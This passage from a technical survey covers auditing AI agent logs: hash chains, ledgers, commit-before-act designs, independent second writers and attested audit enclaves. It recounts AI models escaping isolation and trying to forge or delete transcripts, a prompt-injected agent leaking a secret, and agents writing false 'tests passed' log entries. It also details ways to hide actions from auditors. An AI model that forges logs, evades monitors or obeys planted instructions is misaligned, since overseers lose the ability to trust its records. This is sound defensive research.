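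*Building Trust in Autonomous Commerce* (2026) estimates a lower price on Ethereum of about $1.50 per root, or 0.66 ether a day at one root a minute. The estimate covers only sending 32 bytes, whereas Agent Flight Recorder's program also stores data and uses about four times as much computation. The paper puts the daily cost below 0.007% of $1 million in transactions, but at $1.50 per root, a day's 1,440 roots cost $2,160, or about 0.2%.

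*A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (Brömme, 2026) cites a 2026 incident in which OpenAI's models escaped their isolation during security tests and attacked systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Investigators found attempts to forge, edit or delete transcripts. Brömme proposes immediately anchoring high-impact events, such as human approvals and external tool calls, and collecting routine messages into periodic batches. The paper contains no measurements.

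For the payment agent, this would leave the operator much less time to replace entry 1,150 than an hourly root would. But if only payments trigger an immediate anchor, anyone reading the blockchain can count the payments and see when each one happened. The operator could hide this pattern by anchoring at fixed short intervals, whether or not the agent has made a payment.

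## Committing a record before the agent's action takes effect

A blockchain, ledger or witness can protect a log only from the moment it receives a commitment. According to Brömme, a commitment shows that a record existed in a particular form at or before that time. It does not show what the record looked like earlier.

If the operator kept the payment agent's March log as an ordinary file and did not hash it until the auditor's query arrived on 2 April, it could first replace the unapproved payment with a database lookup. It could then compute 1,200 hashes in well under a second and submit an unbroken chain. *BioFirewall* (2026), which describes a screening system for AI agents that design genomes, acknowledges this weakness in its current release, where one party controls both the log and the verifier.

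Committing heads more often shortens the time in which an operator can do this, but some time always remains if the agent acts first. The alternative is to commit the record before letting the agent act.

### Three orders of logging and acting

A record is *durable* if it would survive a crash. Here, it is *committed* once the operator can no longer change or remove it undetected. A record on the operator's own disk can be durable without being committed. The table shows three possible orders for the unapproved payment at entry 1,150.

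| Order | What a crash can leave behind | What a dishonest operator can hide |
|---|---|---|
| Act, then log | A payment without an entry | The payment, by stopping the software before it writes the entry |
| Log, and act while the commitment is pending | A payment whose entry exists only on the operator's machine | The payment, until the commitment leaves the machine |
| Commit, then act | An entry for a payment that may not have happened | Whether the payment went through, but not that the agent set out to make it |

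Letting the agent act before its record is committed keeps logging from delaying it, but the log can then be missing an entry exactly when something goes wrong. *Janus* (Arslan, 2026) compares 14 agent systems and finds that some choose this order on purpose. One is NovaFabric, which seals agent runs into signed files and whose design requires that logging never stall the agent.

Agent Flight Recorder anchors events in batches and lets the agent act while the commitment is pending. Bindschaedler and colleagues acknowledge that if the blockchain is unavailable, the agent keeps acting and the unprotected stretch of the log grows.

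Committing a record before an action takes effect prevents the operator from seeing the outcome and then deciding whether to record the action. However, this record can contain only what the agent intends to do. The software must record the outcome in a second entry after the action, and the operator can suppress that entry by stopping the machine. An audit program should therefore treat a recorded intention to pay with no recorded outcome as a payment that may have happened, and the auditor should check with the bank.

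### Agent software that logs first

Databases have long recorded each change before applying it so that they can recover from crashes, a method called write-ahead logging. *LogAct* (Balakrishnan, Bharambe and colleagues, 2026) applies this method to agents at Meta. One component appends the model's intended action to a shared log, others vote on it, and another appends a decision to commit or abort. The executor acts only after a commit, then appends the result. At most one intended action is open at a time, so a crash leaves at most one action that may or may not have taken effect.

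The executor cannot simply repeat that action after a restart, because it might pay the supplier twice. It records the restart in the log, and the model then proposes steps to find out what happened. These steps go through the same votes. Arslan's system, Janus, may deliver an action twice. It gives each action a key that would let the recipient recognise a repeat, but its proxy for tool servers does not forward that key. *L3M* (2026) describes a third agent runtime that stores each record before it starts the model call, tool call or message that the record authorises.

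Arslan tested the order by killing Janus's coordinating process at every transition between steps. After 144 kills in one setup and 81 in another, every workflow resumed and reached the same outcome as an uninterrupted run. The median delay per checked step was 5.4 milliseconds on an empty log, and 13.5 milliseconds with eight steps running at once and 2,000 workflows already in the log.

These tests concern durability. Arslan also killed the main log writer and switched to its copy, which lacked one of the 40 writes that the main writer had acknowledged. More importantly for an audit, Arslan states that whoever holds the log writer's signing key can produce a consistent false history. Logging an action before it takes effect therefore protects an honest operator from crashes and from a tricked agent, but it does not protect an auditor from a dishonest operator.

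The record must also match the action. While preparing the evaluation, Arslan found that Janus tied a person's approval to an attempt at a step rather than to the exact proposal. An approval for a payment of 100 could therefore count for a payment of 1,000,000. The log was in the right order, and an audit that rechecked each decision separately could not detect the substitution.

Rhodes and Kang (2026), in *Proof of Execution*, state the condition formally. For every lasting change m that an agent makes, the log must contain an event e that records it, with

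Seal(e) < Commit(m),

where Seal(e) is the time at which the recorder fixes the event and Commit(m) the time at which the change takes effect. They derive this from a rule about credentials. Only one component, the effector, may hold the credentials for making changes, and it must obtain a signed acknowledgement from the recorder before it uses them. Their proof assumes that the recorder's signing key is safe, so in an audit the recorder has to be outside the operator's control.

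### CORDE: declare, wait, then send

CORDE, the agent service built by Shiina and colleagues, puts both the agent's software and the recorder in enclaves. It protects the users of a hosted agent from its provider. A user's data stays inside the enclave unless the agent needs to send some of it out, for example in a web search. Before it does, the service must *declare* the data by recording the user, the exact contents, the recipient and a reason. A tool call then takes four steps:

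1. The agent's software builds the declaration from the request it is about to send.
2. It submits the declaration to a ledger service, which runs on CCF in separate enclaves.
3. The ledger commits the declaration and confirms it.
4. The agent's software sends the request. If no confirmation arrives, it sends nothing.

Shiina and colleagues considered sending each declaration straight to the user and waiting for a reply, but the agent would then have to stop whenever the user was offline.

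The CORDE demonstration uses an agent that has promised to keep a user's reference number secret. The user asks for a café's opening hours, and the café's web page contains a planted instruction to send the number to another address. The agent obeys by making a second request, but its answer to the user contains only the opening hours. The declaration for the second request shows the full address, including the secret number. CORDE does not prevent the leak, but the provider cannot conceal it.

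### The seven requirements

Shiina and colleagues set three requirements for the inference service, which runs the agent and the model, and four for the ledger.

| Requirement | What it demands |
|---|---|
| I1 | The service sends data out only after the ledger has confirmed a declaration with the same user, contents and recipient |
| I2 | Each instance of the service uses one ledger, identified by a fixed measurement and public key, and reports both truthfully when asked |
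| I3 | The key that encrypts saved conversations never leaves the instance |
| L1 | The ledger confirms a declaration only after committing it |
| L2 | A successful read returns, unaltered, every declaration committed for that user before the read began |
| L3 | The ledger creates its key pair inside the enclave, never changes it, and signs every response with it or with a key that it certified |
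| L4 | The ledger releases a conversation key only to an instance that has the expected measurement and is bound to this same ledger |

Under I1 and L1, the record is committed before the action takes effect, and L2 keeps the record from disappearing. I2 and L3 let a user check that the agent writes to the same ledger the user reads. I3 and L4 extend this check to conversations the provider saves and later resumes.

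### Typed values that enforce the order

A programmer could easily forget to declare one request among many, so CORDE makes the compiler check the order. The agent's software is written in Rust, a programming language that tracks which part of a program owns each value.

Data from a user arrives as a `UserValue`, whose contents ordinary code cannot read. The library's `declare` function takes a `UserValue`, a recipient and a reason, and returns a `DeclaredValue` only after the ledger confirms the declaration. Functions that send data out accept only a `DeclaredValue`. The library checks that the declared recipient matches the destination and sends the recorded contents, so the software cannot declare a payment of 100 and send one of 1,000,000.

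Code cannot copy a `DeclaredValue`, and sending it uses it up, so one declaration permits at most one request. If the machine crashes after the commitment, the value is lost from memory, but the ledger keeps the declaration even though the request may never have been sent. A tool's reply becomes a new `UserValue`, which the software must declare before passing it to anyone else.

The agent still has to work with the raw text, for example to choose a tool, but it may do so only inside marked blocks of code, whose results the library wraps again automatically. A separate checker follows every function that these blocks call and rejects any that could write to a file or a network connection. The six blocks contain 184 lines, but the checker also followed their calls into libraries and examined 41,622 low-level statements in about seven and a half minutes. It does not examine the model server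 or the code that talks to the ledger, which a reviewer has to read.

### Reading back every declaration

The ledger numbers each user's declarations consecutively from 1. To read them all, the user sends a fresh nonce, and the ledger signs the user's identity, the nonce and the latest number, n. Each declaration comes with signed evidence of its contents, user and number. The user accepts the result only if every number from 1 to n is present.

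If the payment agent used such a ledger and had made 1,200 declarations, the operator could not present the first 1,149 as complete, because the signed n would be 1,200. An older signature with a lower n would contain the wrong nonce. CORDE waits for a commit before it confirms a declaration or answers a read, to avoid CCF's early replies and stale reads.

### Two genuine services with different ledgers

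All of these checks can succeed while the auditor reads the wrong ledger. The operator could do this as follows:

1. It starts two copies of the ledger program, A and B. They run the same code, so they have the same measurement.
2. It connects the payment agent to A, which records the unapproved payment.
3. It connects a second copy of the agent, which does only harmless work, to B.
4. When the auditor asks for the records, the operator provides those from B.

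B's attestation and the agent's are both genuine. B's signature covers the auditor's nonce, and no number is missing. Both ledgers satisfy L2, which concerns whether each ledger is complete on its own.

The measurements cannot reveal the switch. Each ledger creates its key pair after it starts, so the key is not part of the measured program, and the agent's software receives the ledger's key as a setting at startup. CORDE therefore identifies each ledger by its public key. Before submitting any data, a user connects to the inference service, checks its attestation and asks which ledger key it uses. The user later accepts only records that verify under that key. In the attack above, the agent would report A's key, so B's records would fail the check.

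A provider could also wait until the user goes offline, start another instance connected to B, and load the saved conversation into it. L4 prevents this because ledger A holds the conversation key and will not release it to an instance bound to B.

CORDE's users protect themselves by refusing to send data to a service with the wrong key. In an audit, the operator of the payment agent supplies its own data and has no reason to refuse, so someone else has to check for the right key. For example, the auditor could record the key when the log begins, and the bank could accept payment requests only from an agent instance bound to that key.

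### What the wait costs

Shiina and colleagues measured the delay on AppWorld, a benchmark in which agents complete tasks through simulated versions of services such as Amazon and Spotify. They ran each of 723 tasks once with CORDE and once with the same agent in an enclave without declarations. The ledger had three nodes, and the model, Qwen3-32B, ran on an NVIDIA H100.

| Measure | Without declarations | With CORDE |
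|---|---|---|
| Mean time per task | 153.66 s | 154.34 s |
| Tool calls per task | 18.54 | 18.54 |
| Tasks completed successfully | 96 | 96 |
| Mean time per declaration | None | 43.19 ms |

The added time was 0.44%. Both versions made the same model requests and tool calls in every task, so the agent's behavior did not cause the difference. The low 13% success rate is therefore due to the model and its setup, not the declarations.

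The overhead is small mainly because the model is slow. The agent made a tool call about every eight seconds, and running the model took nearly all of that time. An agent that made two calls a second, one after another, would spend nearly 9% of its time on 43-millisecond declarations.

In a separate test with 1-kilobyte declarations, the ledger levelled off at about 880 commits a second. Raising the number of simultaneous requests from 64 to 256 left throughput unchanged but increased 95th-percentile latency from 153 to 399 milliseconds. At AppWorld's rate of declarations, one such ledger could serve roughly 7,300 tasks at once. The 200 busy agents that together write 100 entries a second would use about 11% of its capacity, even if they declared every entry.

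To check completeness, Shiina and colleagues recorded the requests that arrived at the simulated services. All 13,402 matched the retrieved declarations one to one, including tool names and arguments. The researchers also made commits fail on purpose and confirmed that the corresponding requests were not sent. The tests cover only these runs and failures and do not prove that the software satisfies all seven requirements.

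### What CORDE assumes about its ledger

CORDE assumes that the operator cannot copy the ledger's protected memory or return it to an earlier state. If the operator could restore the memory to its state after declaration 1,149, the ledger would use its genuine key to sign 1,149 as the latest number, along with the auditor's new nonce. An operator under audit should therefore run none of the ledger's machines, as with Nimble.

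The ledger also depends on enough of its nodes staying up. If so many fail at once that the ledger cannot regain a majority, CORDE does not rebuild it from the encrypted files on disk. CCF offers a recovery procedure, but Shiina and colleagues chose not to rely on it. A replacement ledger has a new key, so a user who asks for the old records gets an error.

This prevents the provider from presenting an old copy as complete, but it also lets the provider destroy the evidence by switching the nodes off. Shiina and colleagues rely on the fear of losing users' trust to deter this, but that fear may not stop an operator facing an audit. For future work, they suggest a copy for each user or a read-only archive. An auditor could keep such a copy by fetching new declarations daily. This would limit the loss to one day's records, but the auditor would also hold their contents. If the contents are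 private, the auditor could fetch only the signed latest number and would at least know how many records were missing.

### Omega: a log inside the agent's own enclave

*Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* (Bodea, Misono and colleagues, 2025) describes Omega, a system that puts many agents and their log into a single protected virtual machine. An orchestrator outside the agents' sandboxes intercepts each tool call and each message to another agent, checks it against a policy and forwards it only if the policy allows it. Omega logs the agents' model and tool calls, the policy decisions and the results. It encrypts each stored entry together with a value from a trusted counter, for which the paper cites ROTE among other designs.

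Omega builds its log entries in protected memory and writes them to disk in batches. Its design does not require a tool call to wait for its batch, so the call can take effect before its entry is committed. If the operator stopped the virtual machine just after the unapproved payment, the entry could be lost before it reached the disk. The counter would not show the loss, because it advances only when Omega stores an entry.

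When a task ends, the user receives the result with the relevant part of the log, which is convenient for checking that task. An auditor weeks later needs the whole log and evidence of where it ends, such as the signed latest number that CORDE provides.

Omega's advantage is that it can stop an action as well as record it. In tests with planted instructions, agents attempted the harmful tool call in about 98% of cases, and Omega's policies blocked every attempt. A policy check took about 40 milliseconds, about as long as a CORDE declaration. However, the tested prototype lacked the hardware privilege levels meant to separate the agents from the orchestrator and the log. Bodea and colleagues estimated that adding them would slow an agent by at most 0.03%.

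## Actions that never reach the log

If the payment agent pays the supplier without logging the payment, its March log has 1,199 entries. The hash chain has no breaks, the counter stands at 1,199, the ledger and the witnesses hold the head for 1,199 entries, and the audit enclave counts zero unapproved payments. Committing each record before the action takes effect does not help if the payment bypasses the software that makes the commitments.

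A log has *integrity* if nobody has changed, removed or reordered its entries since the agent's software wrote them. It is *complete* if it has an entry for every action that should have one. Hash chains, counters, ledgers and witnesses protect only integrity. Bindschaedler and colleagues explicitly exclude completeness from the goals of their recorder. *AuthGuard-R* (2026), which describes a defence for robots controlled by language models, defines log tampering as a game in which the attacker receives the whole log and wins by producing a different one that matches the same externally held hash. This definition assumes that a trusted component recorded every event correctly.

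An action can also be logged with too little detail to reconstruct it. *Auditable Agents* (2026) gives the example of a log that shows a database call without the query or the returned data. The paper therefore measures separately whether an action appears in the log and whether the entry has enough fields to reconstruct the action.

### Two histories with the same log

Zhao proves that an operator's own log cannot establish completeness, using a model in which the operator writes the agent's log and may leave out actions but never records one that did not happen. Independent writers, such as a bank, accurately record what passes through them, and the operator cannot alter their records. A rule for judging a claim is *sound* if it returns "supported" only when the claim is true and "contradicted" only when it is false.

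Take the claim that every payment the agent made in March had an earlier approval, and a rule that reads only the agent's log.

1. In history A, the agent made only approved payments, and its log has 1,199 entries.
2. In history B, the agent did the same things but also made one unapproved payment, which its software did not log. The log has the same 1,199 entries.
3. The rule reads the same entries, signatures and log head in both histories, so, as with the backup from entry 1,100, the only sound verdict is "undecidable".

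The argument applies to any log that appears to support the claim, because the operator could always have made one more payment without logging it. A rule that reads only the operator's records can therefore never return "supported". Adding signatures, hash chains or outside checkpoints of the same entries doesn't help, because they would be identical whether or not the operator made the unlogged payment.

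A counter or ledger can expose an old backup because it registered the later entries before the operator removed them. The unlogged payment never reached either one, so only somebody else's record of the payment can distinguish B from A.

The proof concerns certainty, not likelihood. An auditor may have good reason to think history A is far more probable, for example because the agent's software has been reliable for years. Zhao leaves out sampling and materiality, which professional auditors use in such judgements.

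### One exception can refute the claim

Contradicting a claim takes less evidence than supporting it. Suppose the log does contain entry 1,150, and a separate authorization server, which issues all approvals, has a complete record for the period with no approval for that payment. The claim is then false in every history that fits these records, even if a hundred other log entries are missing, because none of them could supply the approval.

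The approval record has to be complete because the violation is a missing approval. In one of Zhao's examples, the authorization server's log for the relevant hour disappeared during a storage migration. The correct verdict on that email is "undecidable", and the lost log is a separate finding. Similarly, if the payment agent's approvals exist only in its own log, a count of 1 could mean that someone approved the payment but the software lost the entry.

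Approvals that only the operator records cannot support the claim either. The agent's software could have written the approval itself, and the log would look the same as if a person had given it. An auditor therefore needs independent evidence of both the payments and the approvals before returning "supported".

### What Hearsay found in real agent logs

Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Hearsay*, tested how far an outsider can check the log that an agent's software writes. They first had a language model examine the source code of 16 agent frameworks and required it to cite a file and line for each verdict. None of the frameworks kept a record that an outsider could check without trusting the software that wrote it. Three kept an append-only log written by the agent's software, and one of these added a checksum that the same software computed. The other thirteen kept no such log.

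The researchers then added a hash chain to the log of aider, a coding agent, and made aider write false logs. In 14 runs it left out the model's reply. In another 14 it added a statement that all the tests had passed, which the model never wrote. The chain verified in all 28 runs, because aider computed each hash over whatever it wrote to the log.

Another coding agent, SWE-agent, lost log entries even though nobody had modified it. In 28 runs with OpenAI's GPT-5.5, its saved logs lacked 37 of the 412 tool calls that the model had requested, and the losses affected 19 runs. For 21 of the missing calls, the model had sent several calls in one reply. For 14, it had used an argument that SWE-agent does not accept. SWE-agent refused such replies and asked the model to try again, but logged neither the reply nor the refusal. The refused calls never took effect, but their absence from the log still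 matters to an auditor who wants to know whether the agent ever attempted a forbidden payment.

Careful reading did not reliably reveal missing or false entries. Dai and colleagues altered one item in each of 115 logs and showed the altered and original versions separately to language models and people. One model flagged 49% of the altered logs and 5% of the originals. Another flagged 85% of the altered logs, but also 42% of the originals. Groups of three people, deciding by majority, flagged 37% of the altered logs and 10% of the originals.

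### A ledger outside the agent's software

A *second writer* is a party outside the agent's software that independently records the same actions. In Hearsay's experiments, a logging proxy recorded everything that passed between the agent's software and the model, and another program recorded the processes started and files changed on the machine. The agent's software could not edit the resulting ledger.

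Two mechanical checks compared this ledger with the agent's log. One looked for ledger items missing from the log, which indicate an omission. The other looked for log items missing from the ledger, which indicate an invented or altered entry.

| Test | False or altered logs reported | Clean logs flagged as containing false entries |
|---|---|---|
| aider writes false logs as it runs | 28 of 28 | 0 of 28 |
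| Altered logs from runs held out while the checks were written | 109 of 115 | 1 of 115 |
| Altered logs from runs with GPT-5.5, with all rules fixed beforehand | 64 of 66 | 0 of 84 |

The last row is the strongest evidence. In the held-out test, the researchers wrote some of the exceptions for harmless mismatches after seeing the logs. With only the exceptions named beforehand, the check would have flagged 37 of the 115 clean logs. In the GPT-5.5 test, the omission check also flagged 15 of the 84 clean logs, all 15 from SWE-agent. These flags were correct because the logs lacked tool calls.

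A low rate of false alarms could mean that the checks were too lenient. To rule this out, Dai and colleagues compared 199 clean logs with the ledger from a run of a different task, and the checks flagged all of them.

The ledger's position also affects which tampering it can reveal. In another experiment, a program changed the output of failing software tests to "passed" before it reached the model or the log. The proxy recorded the false output because that is what the model saw. The record of processes, however, included the exit code, a number that shows whether a program succeeded. The exit code revealed the change in all 11 runs where the program had a failure to hide, with no false alarms in 14 honest runs.

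These results assume that the agent's software may be dishonest but that the operator, who runs the ledger, is honest. Auditing the operator requires a record that someone else holds. The model provider's stored copies can be that record, and they matched the proxy's records byte for byte for all 708 model calls in the GPT-5.5 test. But in later runs with two other agents, which receive replies as a stream, the provider returned copies of only 192 of 268 calls for one agent and 234 of 316 for the other.

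### Reconciliation in both directions

Reconciliation means comparing two records of the same actions and explaining every difference. For the payment agent, the auditor would compare the agent's log with the bank's record of the account, and both with the authorization server's approvals. The table shows five made-up payments, assuming that the bank's and the authorization server's records are complete.

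| Payment | Agent's log | Bank's record | Approval | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 4,000 | 4,000 | 4,000 | Complies |
| b | 4,000 | 4,000 | None | Violation, so the claim is contradicted |
| c | None | 2,500 | None | Missing from the log; a violation if the agent made the payment |
| d | 900 | None | 900 | Failed, still pending or invented |
| e | 700 | 7,000 | 700 | The log gives the wrong amount, and the payment exceeds the approval |

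An auditor who only traced log entries to the bank would find d and e but miss c, which they could find by starting from the bank's record. As with the fourth email in Zhao's example, the auditor can attribute c to the agent only if the bank also records which software or person used the account. The bank can do this by giving the agent its own credential that nobody else can use.

Each entry in one record may match only one entry in the other. Suppose the agent pays a supplier 500 twice in a day but logs only one of the payments. A program that only checks whether the log contains a payment of 500 to that supplier will accept both. Hearsay's check had the same gap. A language model that knew the rules wrote 100 false entries to try to get past it. The check rejected all 65 entries with new text but accepted all 35 that repeated a genuine sentence. The researchers then tightened a stricter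 version of the check, in which each ledger item can match only one log entry. It caught all 50 attempts in the second round, but also flagged 2 of 21 clean logs from one agent.

Checking a log against a list of expected actions is less reliable than comparing it with a second record. *DFAH-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for financial agents, deleted all the tool calls from 48 logs. A check for required calls detected the loss in only 24, because the other logs had contained only optional calls. Comparison with a second record, written as each tool finished, detected the loss in all 48. However, the same process produced both records, so a fault or an attacker in that process could have corrupted both.

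### Where a second writer can sit

Each possible second writer sees a different part of an action.

| Second writer | What it can record | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Model provider | Prompts and replies, including requested tool calls | Whether a call ran, and actions the software takes without asking the model |
| Tool gateway | Calls it allows or denies, with their arguments | Tools that the agent reaches by another route |
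| Payment or mail system | Payments or emails that took effect | Attempts that never reached it |
| Authorization server | Approvals and what they cover | Whether the agent used them |

According to *Overeager Coding Agents* (2026), an observer that watches only the command line misses the file reads and edits that coding agents make with built-in tools. The paper's test system therefore also collects the agent's own event stream, which records those actions but depends on the agent's software.

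A gateway that runs on a different machine from the agent, such as Kodathala's, counts as independent only if the operator does not control that machine.

*Notarized Agents* proposes Sello, a protocol in which the second writer is the service that receives the call and publishes an encrypted receipt. The agent presents an access token containing its owner's public key, which the service uses to encrypt the receipt. The receipt records the type of action, the result, the time, and hashes of the input and output.

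Neither the agent nor the operator can forge a receipt without the service's signing key. Creating a receipt took a median of 0.45 milliseconds of processing, and each receipt is 467 bytes. An operator that is also the owner could refuse to decrypt the receipts for an auditor. But each receipt carries an unencrypted hash of the access token, so an auditor who knows that hash could still count them.

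An auditor who counts receipts needs a complete list of them. The auditor can verify that a transparency log contains a given receipt, but a dishonest log operator can return only 10 of 20 matching receipts, and all 10 will verify. To avoid this, the auditor can scan the entire log, or services can publish each receipt in several independent logs and the auditor can search them all. A bigger obstacle is that services have little reason to issue receipts. According to the proposal, adoption in 2026 is zero.

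A second writer's record can also be incomplete. Pistachio's *Copilot Broke Your Audit Log, but Microsoft Won’t Tell You* describes how Microsoft's 365 Copilot assistant could summarise a file without the audit log showing that it had opened the file. Asking for a summary without a link was enough to cause this, and it sometimes happened by chance. Microsoft has since fixed the fault. SANS's *What Your M365 Logs Are Not Telling You* (2026) reports that one commonly used table of Microsoft's audit data covers only about 40% of the recorded activity by default, and that nothing in the data shows that the rest is missing. An auditor could test a second writer by carrying out a few known actions and checking that they all appear in its record.

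### Actions that no second writer sees

Comparing two records cannot reveal an action that is missing from both. The agent might delete a file on the operator's own machine, or pay from a bank account the auditor does not know about. A second writer's record supports claims only about actions that must pass through that writer. If the payment account accepts instructions from only one gateway, the gateway's record can cover every payment from that account, but not payments from other accounts.

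*HANSARD* has the operator sign and publish, before the agent starts, a list of the channels that recorders watch and the known channels that they do not. Each recorder numbers the entries on its channel, so a later deletion leaves a gap. An investigator can then tell a missing record from one that nobody planned to keep. The list cannot include channels that the operator has hidden.

### Collusion

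If the operator colludes with a second writer, the original problem returns. Haeberlen, Kouznetsov and Druschel (2007), who present a system for detecting faulty machines in a network in *PeerReview*, show that a fault can stay hidden if only dishonest machines see it. In their example, machine C breaks a rule in its dealings with machine B, and B does not report it. Machine A sees only correct behaviour from B, so it cannot expose C.

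For the payment agent, an intermediary that handles the transfer could take B's role. Adding more second writers helps if they belong to different organisations and see the same payment. If the intermediary hid the payment, the supplier's bank would still have a record of the money arriving. As with witnesses, several second writers run by one organisation count as one.

### Mismatched clocks and identifiers

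The agent's log and the bank's record can also disagree when both are accurate. If the agent logs a payment at 23:59:58 on 31 March and the bank records it at 00:00:03 on 1 April, the payment will appear in the agent's March log but not in the bank's March record. The auditor can avoid this mismatch by reading a few extra days of the bank's record on either side of the month.

A shared identifier makes matching log entries to bank records much more reliable. The agent's software can create a unique number for each payment, log it and send it to the bank as the payment reference. Without this number, the auditor has to match by amount, recipient and approximate time, which fails when an agent makes many similar payments.

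Crashes cause further mismatches because they can leave an action's outcome uncertain. *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail* (2026) points out that a timeout or a lost confirmation can do the same. The log might record a payment as failed when the bank completed it. If the software then tries again, the bank may have two payments where the log has one successful payment. The auditor should investigate such differences before calling them tampering, but cannot give a verdict of "supported" until somebody explains them.

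### The privacy cost

A second record gives another party a copy of sensitive data. The added exposure is small for a bank, which already knows about the payments, but larger for a logging proxy that keeps every prompt and reply. Hearsay's ledger needed at least 1.08 times the storage of the agent logs it checked. In practice it used 2.78 times as much, because two of the agents rewrote their whole log file at every step and the ledger kept each version.

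Zhao recommends that a second writer keep only the fields the decision rule needs, with limits on access and retention. For the April audit, those fields could be the payment reference, amount, recipient, time and approval number, without the prompts or the agent's reasoning. The retention period has to be long enough for the audit, and a customer's erasure request has to reach the second writer as well as the operator.

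Receipts in a public log also expose patterns of activity, because anyone can read which service signed a Sello receipt and which token the agent used, even though the contents stay encrypted. A competitor could count how often a company's agent calls each supplier's system. Changing tokens often would make the calls harder to link, but the auditor would then need a complete list of the tokens, which only their issuer can supply.

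## What the audit enclave must check before it answers

An enclave can trust a log only after comparing it with a head that the operator did not choose. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* separates computational integrity, which shows that a given program produced an output, from data integrity, which shows that the program fetched its input from a particular source. Attestation gives the auditor computational integrity. For data integrity, the auditor must name the log, and the enclave must fetch that log's head from a source the operator does not control.

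The protocol below uses a Nimble ledger for this. It assumes that a logging enclave signs each head and that the operator runs none of the ledger's machines. Just after midnight on 1 April, the logging enclave adds a closing record to the March log as entry 1,201. The record gives the month and the number of entries before it, 1,200. The logging enclave then accepts no more entries for March.

### One audit, step by step

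When the log begins, the auditor records its identity L, which consists of the ledger service's identity, the ledger's label, the logging enclave's public key and the start date. The auditor also computes the measurement that the audit program must have. On 2 April the audit runs as follows:

1. The auditor sends the query Q, the log identity L, the period P (1 to 31 March), a new nonce N and the last head it accepted, which is the one for 1,120 entries from 27 March.
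2. The enclave draws its own random number r and asks the ledger for the newest head. It checks that the receipt contains r and that the logging enclave signed the head.
3. It copies the operator's entries into protected memory and recomputes the hash chain. The number of entries and the last hash must match the head.
4. It checks that the chain has the auditor's old hash at entry 1,120.
5. It checks that the log covers the whole period and that the period is over.
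6. It runs Q over the copied entries.
7. It hashes the request, the head and the result together, places the hash in the report data and obtains a quote.
8. The auditor checks the quote and recomputes the hash.

In pseudocode, the enclave's part is:

```
function audit(Q, L, P, N, old):
    r = random(256 bits)
    head = ledger.read_latest(L.label, r)
    require valid_receipt(head, L.service, r)
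    require valid_signature(head, L.log_key)

    entries = copy_from_operator(1, head.n)
    h = H0;  t = L.start
    for i = 1 to head.n:
        e = parse(entries[i])          # a malformed entry ends the audit
        require e.number == i and e.time >= t
        h = H(h || entries[i]);  t = e.time
        if i == old.n: require h == old.h
    require h == head.h and head.n >= old.n
    require L.start <= P.start
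    if P.end is a date: require t >= P.end

    result = run(Q, entries, P)
    R = H(encode(Q, L, P, N, old, head, result))
    return result, head, quote(R)
```

If a check fails, the enclave returns an error instead of a result. The auditor records the error as a finding, and also records a finding if no answer arrives by a set deadline.

The program copies the entries into enclave memory before it hashes them. If it hashed them in the operator's memory and read them again for the query, the operator could replace entry 1,150 between the two reads.

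The comparison with the head also rules out an empty log. *PerceptFence* (2026), a design for assistants that watch a user's screen, has an audit logger whose chain check accepts an empty or shortened log, as its documentation states. An audit program with only that check would accept a log with no entries and find no unapproved payments in it.

### Why the report data covers each field

The operator carries every message between the auditor and the enclave, so it can change any field that the quote does not cover. None of the changes below affects the program or its measurement.

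| Field left out of the hash | What the operator can then do |
|---|---|
| Query Q | Change the question to payments above €1 million without an approval, and return a true 0 |
| Log identity L | Direct the enclave to a second ledger and logging enclave, which recorded a harmless copy of the agent |
| Period P | Change March to 1–26 March, before the unapproved payment |
| Nonce N | Ask the expected question itself on 27 March, keep the answer 0 and hand it over on 30 March |
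| Old head | Remove it from the request, so that the enclave compares nothing |
| New head | Tell the auditor that the log had only 900 entries, which weakens the comparison in the next audit |
| Result | Change the 1 to a 0 |

Checking the log identity prevents an attack that uses two genuine ledgers. CORDE addresses the same attack by binding each agent instance to one ledger key. The nonce matters most for questions about the current month, because their correct answers can still change. *Freshness for Evidence in CSRs* (Tschofenig, 2026), a draft internet standard, requires the nonce to come from the party that relies on the evidence or from its verifier.

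The enclave uses its own number r as the nonce when it reads the ledger. Without r, the auditor could receive a new answer about an old log.

A SHA-256 hash fills half of the 64-byte report data field. *Two-Way Confidential VMs (2cVM)* (2026), a design for parties that distrust each other, fills the field with a hash of the nonce followed by a hash of a signing key. An audit program could similarly use the spare half for the hash of a key that encrypts further questions. The `encode` function writes the length of each field before the field, so that different sets of fields cannot produce the same string.

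Before comparing R, the auditor must verify that the quote is genuine. *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), an introduction to AMD's enclaves, recommends checking for revoked certificates, rejecting old firmware, and keeping a known good copy of AMD's root key instead of downloading it each time.

A quote describes the program as it started. If a malformed log entry exploited a bug in the program's parser, the operator could take control of the program without changing its measurement. The parser should therefore be small and accept only one strict format.

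### Running the audit until the answer is favourable

An operator can run the audit program as often as it likes and show only the favourable results. Imamura (2026), in *Attestable Audit*, calls this selective disclosure when a software developer does it with attested audits of its code, and proposes that the party relying on the audits prescribe which ones it requires. In the log protocol, the auditor sets the question and the period, and the nonce links each answer to one request.

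An operator gains nothing from repeated runs if a fixed query always gives the same answer for the same head. An audit program that contains a language model is less predictable. Rowstron ran the audit of 21 codebases twice, the second time with a randomly chosen wrong paper attached. Three of the questions concerned only the code, yet 18 of the 63 answers to them changed. An operator could exploit this variation by restarting the enclave with the auditor's nonce until the enclave gave an answer the operator liked. The program can prevent this by deriving the model's random choices from N, if the model software otherwise gives repeatable results.

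Encrypting the answer for the auditor would not stop an operator from withholding an unfavorable one, because the operator has the log and the query's source code and can work out the answer before the audit starts.

### Current now and complete for March

A fresh head shows that the log is current, but not that it is complete for a given month. If the auditor had asked at 10:00 on 30 March, the head would have covered every entry so far, but March still had almost two days to run. The enclave could have supported only the claim "no unapproved payment among the first n entries". The protocol allows such a question if the auditor leaves the end of the period open.

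Before it answers a question about all of March, the audit enclave requires a log entry dated 1 April or later. The logging enclave never dates an entry earlier than the previous one, so no March entry can follow the April one. The closing record provides the April entry even if the agent was idle at the end of March, so the audit enclave can tell an idle agent from a truncated log.

This reasoning depends on the logging enclave's clock. If the operator could set the clock forward, it could make the enclave close March's log on 27 March, and the unapproved payment would appear in April's log. An auditor who checks every month would still find it. An auditor interested only in March can check when an outside witness received the closing record. A witness timestamp of 27 March on a record dated 1 April would expose the false clock.

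Later events can also change the meaning of a March entry. The bank's response to a payment sent at 23:59:58 on 31 March goes into April's log, as does a note that the operator erased a March payload at a customer's request. For a final answer, the enclave should load April's log up to its current head and look for entries that refer to March entries.

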